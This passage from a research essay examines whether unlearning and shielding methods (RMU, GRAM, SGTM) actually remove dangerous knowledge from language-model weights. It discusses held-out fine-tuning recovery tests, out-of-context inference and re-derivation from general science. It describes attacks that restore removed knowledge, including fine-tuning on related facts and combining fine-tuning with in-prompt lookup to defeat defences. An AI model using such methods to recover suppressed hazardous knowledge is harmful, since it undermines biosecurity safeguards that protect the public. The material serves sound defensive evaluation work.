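
The number of fine-tuning steps a model needs to recover unlearned facts is hard to interpret without a comparison model that never learned them. Some unlearning methods also slow fine-tuning without removing any knowledge. To avoid these problems, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, split the unlearned facts at random, fine-tuned the model on one set, and tested it on the other.

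The facts have to be independent. For example, knowing the years of some twentieth-century events shouldn't reveal the years of others. If fine-tuning on the first set restores the answers to the second, the model must have had those answers already, since the fine-tuning text didn't contain them. Deeb and Roger measure

recovery rate = held-out accuracy of the unlearned model / held-out accuracy of the original model

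with both models fine-tuned on the first set beforehand.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning it on 628 facts and holding out 157. They tested three unlearning methods: RMU, one that trains against the unwanted text, and one that teaches wrong answers. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that kept general performance nearly intact. One experiment strengthened RMU until general accuracy fell to 25%, and fine-tuning still restored much of the forgotten knowledge.

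Two controls make the result more convincing. The first used invented people with random birth years. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on some of these birthdays but never taught it the rest, and it got at most 31.2% of the rest right, compared with 25% for guessing among four answers. Choosing the best of several learning rates and stopping points could account for some of that excess. In the second control, they taught a model the birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide some of them. This training cut accuracy on the hidden birthdays to 35%. Fine-tuning on others brought it back to 83%, which shows that the test can recover knowledge known to remain in the model.

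Nobody appears to have published this test on a shielded core. The closest experiment is the Harry Potter one, but its passages all come from one series, so they are far from independent. The test would suit GRAM particularly well, because its core may have learned parts of facts that it can't express without the module. Fine-tuning on some of these facts might build a replacement for the missing part, which would bring back the other facts too.

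The developer could also use the invented facts from a membership audit here, provided their answers are random. After ablation, the developer would fine-tune the core on half of the facts that went into training and test it on the other half. A core with no leakage could only guess, however long the fine-tuning lasted, so the developer could compare its score with chance and wouldn't need a filtered model. With 1,000 held-out questions and four answer choices each, a score above about 27.3% would be evidence of leakage at the 5% level. With the module on, the model should score far higher on the same test, which would confirm that it had learned the facts.

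A model that scores no better than guessing may still have the missing knowledge. Deeb and Roger expect their test to fail if each fact is hidden in a different place in the model, because uncovering one would not uncover the others. Fine-tuning also recovered less than 35% of the birthdays after two of the unlearning methods, possibly because facts taught in a short burst after pretraining are easier to remove. Invented facts should therefore be added throughout the main training run. The method also can't test a general skill such as programming, because training on some problems teaches skills that help with others.

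### From a low loss to a useful answer

The fine-tuning tests on SGTM and GRAM used base models, without instruction tuning, and measured loss instead of answers to practical questions. Instruction tuning could make leftover knowledge easier to use.

Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to chat, asked them common health questions, and had a Claude model judge the answers. The token-filtered models answered correctly roughly a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, but didn't do much worse on everyday requests. They could produce medical words if the question contained some, but almost always used them wrongly. This is some evidence that the filtered models' high medical loss reflected missing knowledge, and that chat training didn't restore it.

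The same models could still recognise medicine. A simple classifier trained on their internal activations separated medical from other tokens almost as well as one trained on the unfiltered model, and the gap shrank as models grew. A decoder that detects virology in a core's activations would therefore be weak evidence of leakage, because a model can recognise a subject without knowing much about it. Recognition can even help a model refuse questions. After training to refuse health questions, the model that had seen placeholders refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model.

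### Knowledge that needs no leak

Sometimes a core answers correctly because permitted text contains enough clues. In the Wikipedia test, for example, each inferred fact appeared in only one article, yet a model retrained without that article still got it right. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that the model inferred such facts from shared knowledge or from a closely related article.

Models can also combine clues from many documents. Suppose each of a hundred documents gives the distance from an unnamed city to one known city. Together they identify the city, though no single document does. Treutlein and colleagues tested this kind of inference in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), using five fine-tuning tasks whose training examples only implied some piece of information. The models could state the information outright and use it in new tasks, without writing out any reasoning. Fine-tuning sometimes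 worked even when putting the same examples in a prompt did not. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which suggests that larger models are better at this.

Related experiments support the same conclusion. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes training a model on statements that a fictional chatbot speaks German. When later prompted to answer as that chatbot, the model replied in German. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from training documents to interpret later examples.

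A filter that judges documents one at a time can't prevent this, because each document may be harmless by itself. However, these experiments used small, purpose-built puzzles, and working out one hidden fact from a set of clues is much easier than reconstructing a scientific field. *Connecting the Dots* calls for more realistic experiments.

A core model may infer restricted knowledge from clues in permitted text, which a test could mistake for leakage. Comparing the core with filtered reference models mostly solves this problem, since they were trained on the same clues. But if the core has learned all but one step of an argument from permitted text, a very small leak could supply the missing step and allow several new conclusions, while hardly changing the average loss. A test could look for this by asking both the core and the filtered models questions that require several facts at once.

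### Re-deriving what was removed

A broader objection to shielding is that people worked out every existing dangerous technique at some point, so a sufficiently capable model might do the same from general science. A commenter on *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* argued that a model with no direct instructions might still infer them from general knowledge if a user described the desired result. If so, removing specialist papers would protect only against models too weak to work out the techniques without them.

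Supporters of shielding can correctly point out that re-derivation isn't leakage and is equally possible after data filtering, so it is no reason to prefer one method over the other. But this doesn't help the biosecurity team, because the model might still re-derive the missing knowledge.

A second reply is that removing the knowledge forces an attacker to take extra steps, some of which are easy to notice. The online post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues includes this answer in an exchange about models that learn missing material from the prompt. A developer who runs the model on its own servers can monitor what users put into it and step in before it gives dangerous instructions. The user also has to supply a great deal of text, perhaps millions of tokens, and pay for the model to read it.

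This reply is reasonable for a hosted model if the monitoring works. It offers little for a core whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer can't see the prompts and the attacker can also fine-tune the model. O'Brien, summarising the *Deep Ignorance* results, says that none of the tested defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with looking up information in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be similarly vulnerable to information supplied in the prompt, and present the method as one layer of protection among several.

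How quickly the second reply weakens depends on how much help a model needs, which the experiments on shielded cores don't measure. The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, and none of the tests let a core reason at length about a removed subject. Researchers could give a shielded core and several filtered models the same reference documents, tools and time, then compare how many expert questions each answers correctly. They could then repeat the test with fewer and fewer documents. If the shielded core consistently needed fewer documents than the filtered models, that would be evidence of leakage. If all the models needed very few, the shield would have worked as designed, but the developer would still need another way to prevent misuse.
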